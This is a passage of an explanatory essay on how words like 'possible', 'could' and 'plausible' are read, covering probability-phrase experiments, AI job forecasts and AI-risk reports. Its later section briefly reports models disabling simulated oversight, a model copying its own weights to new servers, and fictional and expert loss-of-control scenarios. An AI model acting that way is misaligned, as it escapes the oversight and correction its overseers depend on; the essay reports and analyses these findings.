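Adding a numerical range to the sentence, as in "It is possible (probability between 33% and 66%)", cut the share of readers who chose an extreme rise from 47% to 3% in the first experiment and from 64% to 32% in the second. It did not reliably stop readers from overrating the chance.

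Juanchich and Sirota recommend that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, replace "possible" with "as likely as not", its official term for a chance of 33–66%. This is good advice only if authors also change the outcome they are describing. An author who has the 18-inch rise in mind and changes only the wording turns a loose statement into a false one. The IPCC's scale doesn't define "possible", yet one of its reports used the word 355 times, compared with 80 for "unlikely". Some of those 355 uses were in phrases like "this report was made possible by". Teigen notes that IPCC authors also keep using "can" and "could", which the scale doesn't define either.

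### Does "possible" just mean "up to"?

Perhaps someone who says the battery can last 3.5 hours means that it lasts *at most* 3.5 hours. That would be true of every battery in the batch, so a listener would be right to give it a high probability.

Speakers do seem to have something like this in mind. When Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon let people add a modifier to their "possible" sentences, 72% to 80% of those who did so chose "up to". Teigen and Filkuková found that "up to" was also the most common modifier with "can". The UK government included the "up to" that other writers leave implicit when it wrote that Copilot "could save up to 400,000 hours".

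But listeners don't respond as if they had heard "up to". If the 18-inch sentence means a rise of about 18 inches, the chance is 10%. The chance is the same if it means at least 18 inches, because no projection went higher, and 100% if it means at most 18 inches. People gave a chance of about 50%, which isn't close to any of these.

The answers were too close together for the 50% average to come from a split between people who answered 10% and people who answered 100%. If the people who named a rise at the top end had divided evenly between those two readings, the standard deviation of all the answers (a measure of their spread) would have been at least 27 points, but it was about 21.

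In a more direct test, though of a different word, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023, *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*) told people that a battery was "likely" to last 2.5 hours and asked what the speaker meant. Seventy per cent chose "about 2.5 hours", 21% "at least" and 9% "at most". Those who chose a limit didn't give reliably higher probabilities than the rest. This makes the charitable reading, in which people hear "up to", look weak for "likely". The experiment didn't test "possible", where "up to" comes more naturally, so some readers may still supply it there. A writer who means "up to" can remove the doubt by writing it, and should then say how often the limit is reached.

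### What people say when they choose their own words

In nearly all of the early experiments, researchers supplied the word and participants supplied the outcome. That leaves open whether people are drawn to extreme outcomes in general or only when given the word "possible". Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen ran eight experiments to find out, and their results considerably change how the earlier findings should be interpreted.

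The researchers first asked 114 British adults to fill both gaps in the sentence "It is ... that the battery will last for ... hours". Only 15% of the usable answers named an extreme value. Most people named the most common value and called it "likely", "expected" or something similar, and only 4% used "possible". The task was awkward, and the researchers had to discard more than a quarter of the sentences. But the pattern held when people chose from lists instead, and when the charts were lopsided, with the most common value no longer in the middle. With the lopsided charts, 63% to 70% of people still picked the most common value.

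The extremity effect still appeared, but only with particular words. In the experiment with lopsided charts, people who themselves chose "unlikely", "possible" or "certain" were far more likely to name an extreme value. For the battery, 44% of them did so, compared with 1% of everyone else, though only nine people had chosen one of the three words. Someone who writes that a tool is *likely* to save a certain amount of time probably has the typical case in mind, while someone who writes that it *could* save a certain amount may well be thinking of the best case.

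People also overrated typical outcomes. Those who picked the most common battery life gave it, on average, a 64% chance of being right, but about 30% of the batteries had lasted that long. Even the most likely of five values seldom has a better-than-even chance. A policy paper that replaces "could save five million hours" with "is likely to save two million hours" therefore gives a more typical figure, but its readers will probably still overestimate the chance of that exact number.

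People were reading the charts correctly. In one experiment, Juanchich and colleagues asked people to choose a range of values, then to say how many of the tested batteries had fallen in that range and how probable it was that a battery would. Those who had chosen only the most common range got the count right to within about one percentage point but overestimated the probability by 38 to 40 points. One explanation is that people base the number on the word they have just used, so after calling an outcome "likely" they feel obliged to give it 60% or 70%. The researchers suggest testing this by asking for the probability before the word, but they had not done so.

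They also asked which predictions people accept and which they value. Of the people shown the chart, 84% accepted "It is possible that a Comfor battery will last 3.5 hours" as correct. Only 12% accepted that it "may last 4 hours", which no battery had done. So most readers who can see the evidence expect at least one case before they accept "may". Most readers of a sentence about AI in 2035 have no such evidence, so they can't apply that standard.

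Finally, people ranked statements about the lowest, average and highest battery life, all using "will" and clearly labelled "at least", "on average" and "up to". They found the highest most interesting and the average most useful overall, though in the battery case the average was not clearly ahead of the highest. That may help explain why headlines use the highest figure from a report whose authors would rather discuss the middle one.

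### "Can" on the label

*Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkuková and Teigen, 2012) reports five experiments in which people read statements about cosmetics, drugs and other products, such as that a face cream "can" reduce wrinkles or a medicine "can" cause headaches. They then estimated how many users would experience the effect.

People thought harmful side effects that "can" happen were more common than intended benefits that "can" happen. When the benefit was a side effect, the two estimates were closer. So readers don't attach a fixed number to "can", even within one kind of text. Their estimates seem to depend on what they already expect of a product and on whether the effect is the thing they are paying for.

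A promise with "can" was generally more persuasive than a statement giving the corresponding frequency, while a warning with "can" put people off less than the corresponding statistic did. The word therefore favoured the product in both cases, which is awkward for anyone who writes warnings. Filkuková and Teigen conclude that "can" lets a seller claim that a product is able to do something good while leaving room for minor drawbacks.

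If the face cream result also holds for AI, a company gains from writing that its system "can detect tumours doctors miss" instead of giving a detection rate, and it loses little by adding that the system "can make mistakes". Hospital software is very different from face cream, and its buyers usually ask for the figures, but a patient or a member of parliament may see only the company's claim.

### When a language model reads the word

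Language models now interpret these words too, since they draft and summarise many of the documents that contain them. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven expressions, ten times each, and asked for a number between 0 and 100. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and their answers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave most of the others a higher probability than people had. The biggest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Answers also differed most from one model to another for that word.

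If these results are taken at face value, a person who reads "possible" in a model's answer will hear a lower chance than the model attaches to the word, and a model that summarises a person's "possible" may treat it as an even chance. The size of the gap depends on which human studies the models are compared with. The 37% for people comes from the studies that Mosteller and Youtz pooled in 1990. The models' readings are close to the Norwegian students' 53% and to the 50% that was the most common answer in Wark's survey. The finding that models read "unlikely" and "improbable" as higher than people do rests on the same old studies, as Petridis and colleagues acknowledge.

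Researchers at the University of Southern California found a similar tilt in older models. In *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026), Ballon reports that the models differed from people on 13 of 17 phrases. People took "likely" to mean a chance of roughly two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. The models also did not clearly distinguish between "likely", "very likely" and "probably". In several cases, GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, came closer to people's estimates than GPT-4 did.

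Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 expressions with the numbers people give them. They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and other models answer questions using such expressions, and checked whether the human numbers predicted which answers were wrong. The human numbers predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but often less well than standard statistical measures of a model's uncertainty. Duan and colleagues attributed much of this shortfall to models using words like "possible" to express less uncertainty than people do.

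Petridis and colleagues also tested how well models convert a probability into words and back. They gave a model a number, asked for the phrase that best described it, and then, in a separate query, asked the same model what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 percentage points on average, and most of the larger models by no more than about 8. Some small models did very badly. Mistral-7B was off by 27 points, more than the 25 it would have averaged by always answering "50". If an office used one of these small models to turn a forecaster's 20% into a phrase, and later asked it what the phrase meant, the answer could be far from 20%.

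## How does "could" become "will" in forecasts about jobs and growth?

The experiments tested one sentence on one reader at a time. But a forecast about jobs usually passes through a summary, a news story and a headline before a minister repeats it, and each writer can change it. Most of the changes are omissions. Someone leaves out the condition or the date, counts a job that AI could affect as a job that AI will end, or gives the top of a range as the forecast. These changes can make a claim much stronger even if the word "could" stays in place.

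### Forty-seven per cent

The best-known figure about machines and jobs comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that about 47% of American employment was "at risk" from computers. Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations. With machine learning experts, they judged whether the best available equipment could do all of an occupation's tasks, given enough data, and labelled the occupation 1 for yes or 0 for no.

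Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine ratings in a US Department of Labor survey, such as how much dexterity, originality and persuasion a job needs. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability. They called everything above 0.7 "high risk", and those occupations employed 47% of workers.

In Frey and Osborne's model, a probability of 0.9 means that an occupation's ratings closely resemble those of jobs the experts had called automatable, not that someone in that occupation has a 90% chance of losing the job. When Frey and Osborne tested the model on occupations they had held back, it scored 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the test compared the model's results with the experts' own labels, so it showed that the experts had been consistent, though their labels could still have been wrong.

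Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they were not trying to forecast changes in the mix of occupations. But elsewhere in the paper they argued that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated", and that computers were likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon". Journalists who reported a forecast therefore had a basis for it in the paper.

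Business Insider's *Here's The Percentage Odds That Your Job Gets Replaced By A Robot* quoted the passage about an unspecified number of years, but its headline presented the estimate as personal odds. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, wrote that the researchers had "projected job losses". Even *Behind the headline number*, a paper that attacks the method as too dependent on subjective labels, changed the "unspecified number of years" to "the next 10 to 20 years".

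Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that "our study wasn't even a prediction." They explained that they had estimated what technology was capable of replacing, but not how fast this would happen. They compared this with 1900, when more than 40% of American workers were in farming. Someone who had estimated then how many jobs machines could take over would probably have reached a similar figure, and would have been right about farming, which now employs less than 2%. But the estimate would not have shown when those jobs would go or what the farmers' grandchildren would do instead.

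Their clarification had little effect, even at Oxford. A year later the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), from the institute where Frey ran a research programme, described the paper as "a startling prediction". Oxford also used the paper's fame in its submission to the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's periodic grading of university research. The submission, *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, credits the collaboration with having "transformed public and policy considerations of the future of work". The estimate would probably have had much less influence if everybody had read it as a modest statement about technical capability.

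Osborne and Frey also blurred "could" and "will" slightly in the same article. Their model had classed waiters as automatable although the experts had not, and they wrote that the opening of a restaurant chain without waiters in 2016 had proved the model right. One chain is enough to confirm that a restaurant can do without waiters, but it is almost no evidence of how many waiters will lose their jobs.

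The 47% also depends on setting the cut-off for high risk at 70%. A later study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found 14% of jobs at high risk and another 32% with a risk between 50% and 70%. The OECD would have counted 46% of jobs as high risk if it had set the cut-off at 50%.

### A task is not a job

For language models, the best-known counterpart is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023). It measures *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI is judged able to do or speed up. A task counts as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. The paper's middle measure counts a task in full if the model alone is enough, and as half a task if someone would first have to build software around the model. If a job has ten tasks, of which four need only the model and four need the extra software, it scores (4 + 0.5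 × 4) / 10 = 0.6.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that large language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. They did not predict how quickly anyone would adopt the technology. Someone who reports that AI "threatens 80% of workers" is treating people who may have only a tenth of their tasks affected as if they were about to lose their jobs.

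Even for heavily exposed jobs, whether employment falls also depends on how demand responds. Suppose paralegals spend half their time on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. Each case then needs 75% of the hours it used to, so a firm with the same number of cases needs a quarter fewer paralegal hours. If lower prices bring in a third more cases, the firm needs as many hours as before (0.75 × 4/3 = 1), and if they bring in more than that, it has to hire. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how strongly demand responds. For the same reason, the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes two opposing channels and calls the net effect "still uncertain".

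### Half of all entry-level office jobs

*Behind the Curtain* (2025), from the American news site Axios, reported a much more specific warning in May 2025 from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He said that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This is better than most forecasts because it includes a group of workers, a share and a deadline, but it lacks a probability and a baseline. "Half" might mean half of the jobs that existed in 2025 or half of those that would otherwise exist in 2030.

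The wording was already inconsistent in the original article. Axios quoted Amodei as saying that most workers were unaware "that this is about to happen", which is much stronger than "could". It also described "one very possible scenario" in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, the budget balances and 20% of people have no job. Kent would have objected to "very". The whole scenario can be no likelier than a cure for cancer, which is itself a demanding condition. Axios then described the predicted job cuts in the present tense, with managers who "stop opening up new jobs".

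Other outlets retold the Axios story within a day or two. Morris (2025), in *Fortune*, kept "could" but opened by telling readers that their fears about AI taking jobs were "absolutely correct". Allwork.Space's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Will Swiftly Decimate Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* (2025) has "will" in the headline and "could" in the line directly below it. SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) dropped the doubt from its headline, but its text has "could eliminate up to half", which is weaker than what Axios had published.

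A forecast can also be overstated without a stronger verb. Tech.co's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out White-Collar Jobs* says AI "has the potential" to wipe out half of all white-collar jobs, but the original warning covered only entry-level ones.

Amodei strengthened the claim himself, as journalists had. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* reports that he told Fox News that "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems" and that there "may" be a serious employment crisis. He had dropped both the share of jobs and the deadline, and expressed doubt only about the crisis. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that by May 2026 he was describing how people whose jobs are 90% automated expand the remaining 10% and produce far more. In June he suggested that lasting job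 loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Because he attached no probability to any of these statements, readers can't tell whether he had changed his mind or only his emphasis.

### Forty-seven billion pounds

Forecasts of AI's benefits can also lose their qualifications when people shorten them. When the UK government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI, if fully embraced, can boost productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. It added that these gains, if fully realised, could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. Shortening this to "AI will add £47 billion a year" would omit both conditions and the fact that both figures are upper limits.

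It is also unclear what the £47 billion measures. The British economy is worth roughly £3 trillion a year, and 1.5% of that is £45 billion, so the figure seems to be the extra growth added each year. That would make the economy around £470 billion larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. Many readers will presumably take £47 billion as the whole annual benefit, which by the tenth year would be ten times too small. A reader can therefore underestimate the size of the claimed benefit while overestimating its likelihood.

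A forecast would have to average over different degrees of adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that full adoption has a 10% chance and brings £47 billion, partial adoption has a 50% chance and brings £15 billion, and slow adoption has a 40% chance and brings £5 billion. The expected gain is 4.7 + 7.5 + 2 = £14.2 billion, less than a third of the maximum. The government published the maximum without probabilities, so nobody can do this calculation with real numbers.

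French data give some idea of how far firms are from having "fully embraced" AI. In a Banque de France survey from February to April 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and that 31% of those users, or about one in five of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains. The main obstacle to greater use, named by 38% of firms, was a lack of things to use it for. British firms may differ, and gains from a new technology often arrive late, but these results are a reason to take the condition seriously.

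### What happened to young workers by 2026

Economists can now compare the job forecasts with several years of employment records. The most detailed American figures come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They found no sign of widespread job losses.

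Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. It would be wrong to say that AI has cut young people's jobs by 19%, because the actual fall was 11% and the researchers don't claim that AI caused all of it. The first version of the paper, in 2025, gave a figure of 13%, but that came from a different calculation. Measured the same way throughout, the gap grew from 15% to 19%.

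Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the weaknesses of their result. The employment gap for young workers shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. However, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, a pattern that interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the findings, they write that they don't know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

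Still, the paper's subtitle presents its findings as facts about the "Employment Effects" of AI, even though its abstract cautions against treating the figures as causal estimates. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, refers to "similar negative effects" that other researchers have found in the United States and Britain. The word "effects" presents a correlation as causal without any change of verb.

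Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This resembles the pattern in the United States, where young people lose out mainly because firms hire fewer of them.

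CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada compared Canadian hiring in the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026. For people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI might replace workers. If AI were the main cause of the decline, the second group of jobs should have had the larger fall. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed to tariffs, immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic, and said it was hard to separate their effects from AI's.

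The Bank of Canada looked at how easily unemployed people find work, and its result was less reassuring. Since 2019, finding work has become harder in highly exposed occupations relative to others, while the rate at which people lose or leave jobs has stayed about the same in both groups. The two institutions used different periods and measures, so both may be right. Statistics Canada reported "no broad evidence" of substantial effects, which leaves room for smaller or more local ones. People who repeat this finding can also overstate it by claiming that AI had no effect.

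### Which forecasts the figures can test

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI", according to Lichtenberg.

| Claim | Deadline | Can the 2026 figures test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 47% of US jobs are automatable (Frey and Osborne) | None | No. Employment figures don't measure what machines are able to do |
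| AI "could" wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs (Axios, reporting Amodei) | May 2030 | No. Any outcome is compatible with "could" |
| AI is "set to eliminate" half of them (SiliconANGLE's headline) | May 2030 | Not yet, but people can check it in 2030 |
| Entry-level jobs "will be replaced" (Amodei to Fox News) | None | No |
| AI has already caused widespread job losses | Now | Yes. The American, French and Canadian data all count against it |
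| AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher (McCrory) | July 2027 | Not yet, and then only if economists can isolate AI's share |

SiliconANGLE's exaggerated headline is easier to test than the careful sentence it was based on. Given a definition of an entry-level job, the headline is wrong if most such jobs still exist in 2030.

People sometimes try to test undated claims. *Behind the headline number* compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. This was reasonable, since people were calling them predictions. But Frey and Osborne had set no date, so they could have dismissed five years as too short whatever the comparison showed.

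The 2026 figures show how much would have to change for Amodei's warning to come true. Employment of young workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI, a rough stand-in for entry-level office staff, fell by about 11% in 43 months, or 0.3% a month. To be down by half in May 2030, it would have to fall by about 1.2% a month from June 2026, more than four times as fast. That could happen, since AI is improving quickly and firms may take time to reorganise around it. Lichtenberg goes too far in concluding that the data undermine the "magnitude and timeline" of the warning. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, which rules out the one-year end of Amodei's range, but the range still has nearly four years to run.

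### Whether to discuss the "if" at all

Nordmann objected to conditionals that lose their "if" partly because he regarded ethical concern as scarce. He thought that ethicists who treat imagined futures as imminent waste that concern and neglect present problems. On this view, a government that spends its time designing a response to 20% unemployment may neglect 23-year-olds who can't get a first job this year.

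In her reply, *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), the philosopher Rebecca Roache defended debate about speculative scenarios and argued that avoiding them is not a wise use of ethical concern. She seems right, since 20% unemployment would do so much harm that even a small chance of it deserves some thought. But her argument doesn't justify dropping the "if" when discussing that scenario.

Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has moved on from the scenario to remedies, including wage insurance and a universal basic income. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a worse one, so it costs little if the job losses never come. A government could adopt it because the losses are possible, without knowing how likely they are. A universal basic income costs the full amount whether or not AI takes anyone's job, so a finance minister considering it because of Amodei's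 warning needs to know how likely the warning is to come true.

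## What do the main reports on AI risk claim when they say "plausible"?

Writers on the gravest risks from AI often leave the odds open by calling an outcome "plausible". The word sounds stronger than "possible", since a plausible story has to be coherent, and weaker than "likely". The American intelligence agencies' probability scale, in Directive 203, does not include it. How much it excludes depends on the writer. An international panel applied it to almost every future AI might have, while researchers at RAND, an American institute that works on national security, used it to rule something out.

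### Ten claims from the international report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does for AI roughly what the IPCC does for the climate. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report explains that governments wanted institutions to be able to respond to risks in proportion to "their severity and likelihood". Ten of its claims show how often it gives the likelihood.

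| Kind of claim | What Bengio and colleagues write | What a reader learns about the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition | It happened |
| Observed | Models disabled simulated oversight in a laboratory when told to achieve a goal "at all costs" | It happened, under that instruction |
| Observed | Studies in Denmark and the US found no effect of AI on overall employment | Nothing about later years |
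| Possible | AI could widen inequality within and between countries | Nothing |
| Possible | Dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release | Nothing |
| Plausible | Progress up to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate | Nothing about which is likeliest |
| Plausible to some experts | Loss of control could end in human extinction | Other experts call it implausible |
| Likely | AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks | Better than even, with no date |
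| Likely | Safeguards will likely fail to prevent some incidents | Better than even, with no date |
| Will, with an "if" | If progress keeps its current rate, AI will be able to do software tasks that take engineers several days by 2030 | Close to certain, but only if the condition holds |

The "will" in the last row comes from a box of key points. In the main text of the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that if the trend continues, AI systems "could" complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. A minister who reads only the box therefore gets a firmer forecast than the main text gives.

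The numbers attached to "could" also vary. In the box, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. In the main text, it could grow about 3,000-fold if it keeps growing fivefold each year. The two figures probably count from different years, since three years of fivefold growth gives 5³ = 125 and five years gives 5⁵ = 3,125.

### Slower, the same or faster

Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. As a prediction, this excludes almost nothing except AI systems getting worse, or perhaps progress speeding up only a little. "Plausible that progress could" also hedges twice, which is what Kent disliked about "we believe it likely".

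Read as a description of the evidence, the sentence rules out more. If all three paths are plausible, nobody is justified in being 99% sure of a plateau, or that AI will soon start improving itself very quickly. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little expert consensus on which path is most likely, and they call contingency planning across several scenarios essential. That advice is sensible, but a finance ministry with plans for three futures still has to decide how much to spend on each, and to do that it needs estimates of how likely each one is.

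The OECD supplied four scenarios for the same chapter, which treats them all as plausible. If progress stalls after 2025, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably. If progress slows, AI is a useful assistant. If progress continues, AI does many digital tasks that take a professional a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Each scenario has a historical parallel, such as passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960, or DNA sequencing, which improved at an accelerating rate from 2000. None is assigned a probability. One parallel is enough to show that a technology can follow a given path, but judging which path is most likely would require knowing roughly how often technologies follow each one.

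The OECD's stalling scenario quickly became outdated, because by December 2026 the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress may still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

The probabilities in the chapter come from people who forecast for a living or study AI closely. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. Benjamin Todd reports in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) that models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the experts' forecasts were clearly years too slow. The miss would hardly affect a Brier score, but because the experts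 gave dates, people can see that they were wrong and in which direction.

Bengio and colleagues also report a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record, gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. If "accelerate dramatically" means something like this, "plausible" covered a chance of roughly one in twelve to one in five. A reader who assumed the three paths were equally likely would have put it at one in three.

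They also extended a trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems could finish. In 2025, systems could finish tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that length had been doubling every seven months. At that pace it would have reached about two hours by the end of 2026. By then, models were often finishing day-long tasks. The comparison isn't exact, since "often" isn't the same as an 80% success rate, but the trend has probably steepened. The projection was openly conditional ("if this trend continues"), but readers of cautious reports may least expect such a condition to fail because progress sped up.

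### Experts who disagree about losing control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because the harm could be so severe. An expert could hold both views. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might well call the scenario implausible and still want governments to prepare for it, just as a government should prepare for a 1% chance of losing the payment system if the safeguard is cheap enough.

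Bengio and colleagues don't say how many experts hold each view or what odds they have in mind, so the split could be even or nine to one. They describe loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which is compatible with a chance of 0.01% or 60%.

They are more helpful on the reasons for the disagreement. Loss of control would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. People can collect evidence on each of these conditions. In one laboratory study, for example, a model was told that certain files were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to new servers. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control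 but were improving in the relevant skills.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found that disputes about existential risk are mostly about forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. They used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about things like how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, but if other experts resemble them, they disagree largely about probabilities, and sorting them by whether they find a scenario plausible leaves out most of that disagreement.

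### What RAND tried to rule out

For RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team asked what it could rule out, because it doubted that forecasters' estimates of the odds were much use to policymakers. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat".

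The team tested the claim that no scenario exists in which AI causes human extinction. This is a clever way to handle a possibility claim, because one convincing scenario would refute it, whereas nobody can refute "AI could cause extinction" by waiting to see what happens. The team set aside whether AI would ever try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. It counted only the death of every human as extinction, which excluded catastrophes that left survivors who could rebuild the population.

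The researchers examined three ways AI might cause human extinction. They found that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their finding that there was "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

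A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the researchers thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone. To cause extinction, AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

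The third method was to heat the planet with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons would be enough, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

"Plausible" is informative in the nuclear case because the researchers used it to rule something out and gave physical reasons, so anyone who disagrees can dispute the amount of ash. The researchers conclude that extinction is not plausible unless an actor intends it, and that the actor would still face significant constraints. An AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, be able to deceive or persuade people, and be able to keep running without them. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create such an AI, perhaps by accident.

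None of this is an estimate of how likely extinction is. Vermeer's phrase "very hard" describes the task, and a task that is very hard for people may be easier for a far more capable system. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* nevertheless reported that Vermeer considered extinction "highly unlikely", under a headline saying AI "probably won't kill us all". The article turned a claim about difficulty into one about probability, much as journalists had changed "could" to "will" in stories about jobs.

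The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argued that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after about 1,150 deaths, roughly 0.01% of its 9 million people. The group added that an AI in control could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

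That is a good argument against treating RAND's study as a conclusion about AI risk as a whole. But it doesn't refute RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons, and an army with tanks at the border is only loosely comparable to software. The Observatory admits that its own scenario is speculative and that the debate "hinges on whether one thinks a particular scenario is plausible or not". It closes by claiming that AI "may well" cause extinction, and "may well" is one of the phrases Kent banned.

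Elsewhere, a RAND newsletter promoted an article by RAND researchers called *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. The title clearly separates a possibility ("could") from a judgement of likelihood ("probably won't").

### A story with a year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the future. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and during 2027 its systems come to surpass people at everything. In the "race" ending, the company continues despite signs that its AI has its own goals, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses to make its systems safer, and people survive.

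The writers called the story their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures", and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They found it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was, and knew that many details were unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AI develops in the story.

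Choosing the most likely event at every point would not have produced the most likely kind of story. In Lifland's example, a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome for each month would never include such an event, but the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, although any particular one will probably turn out wrong.

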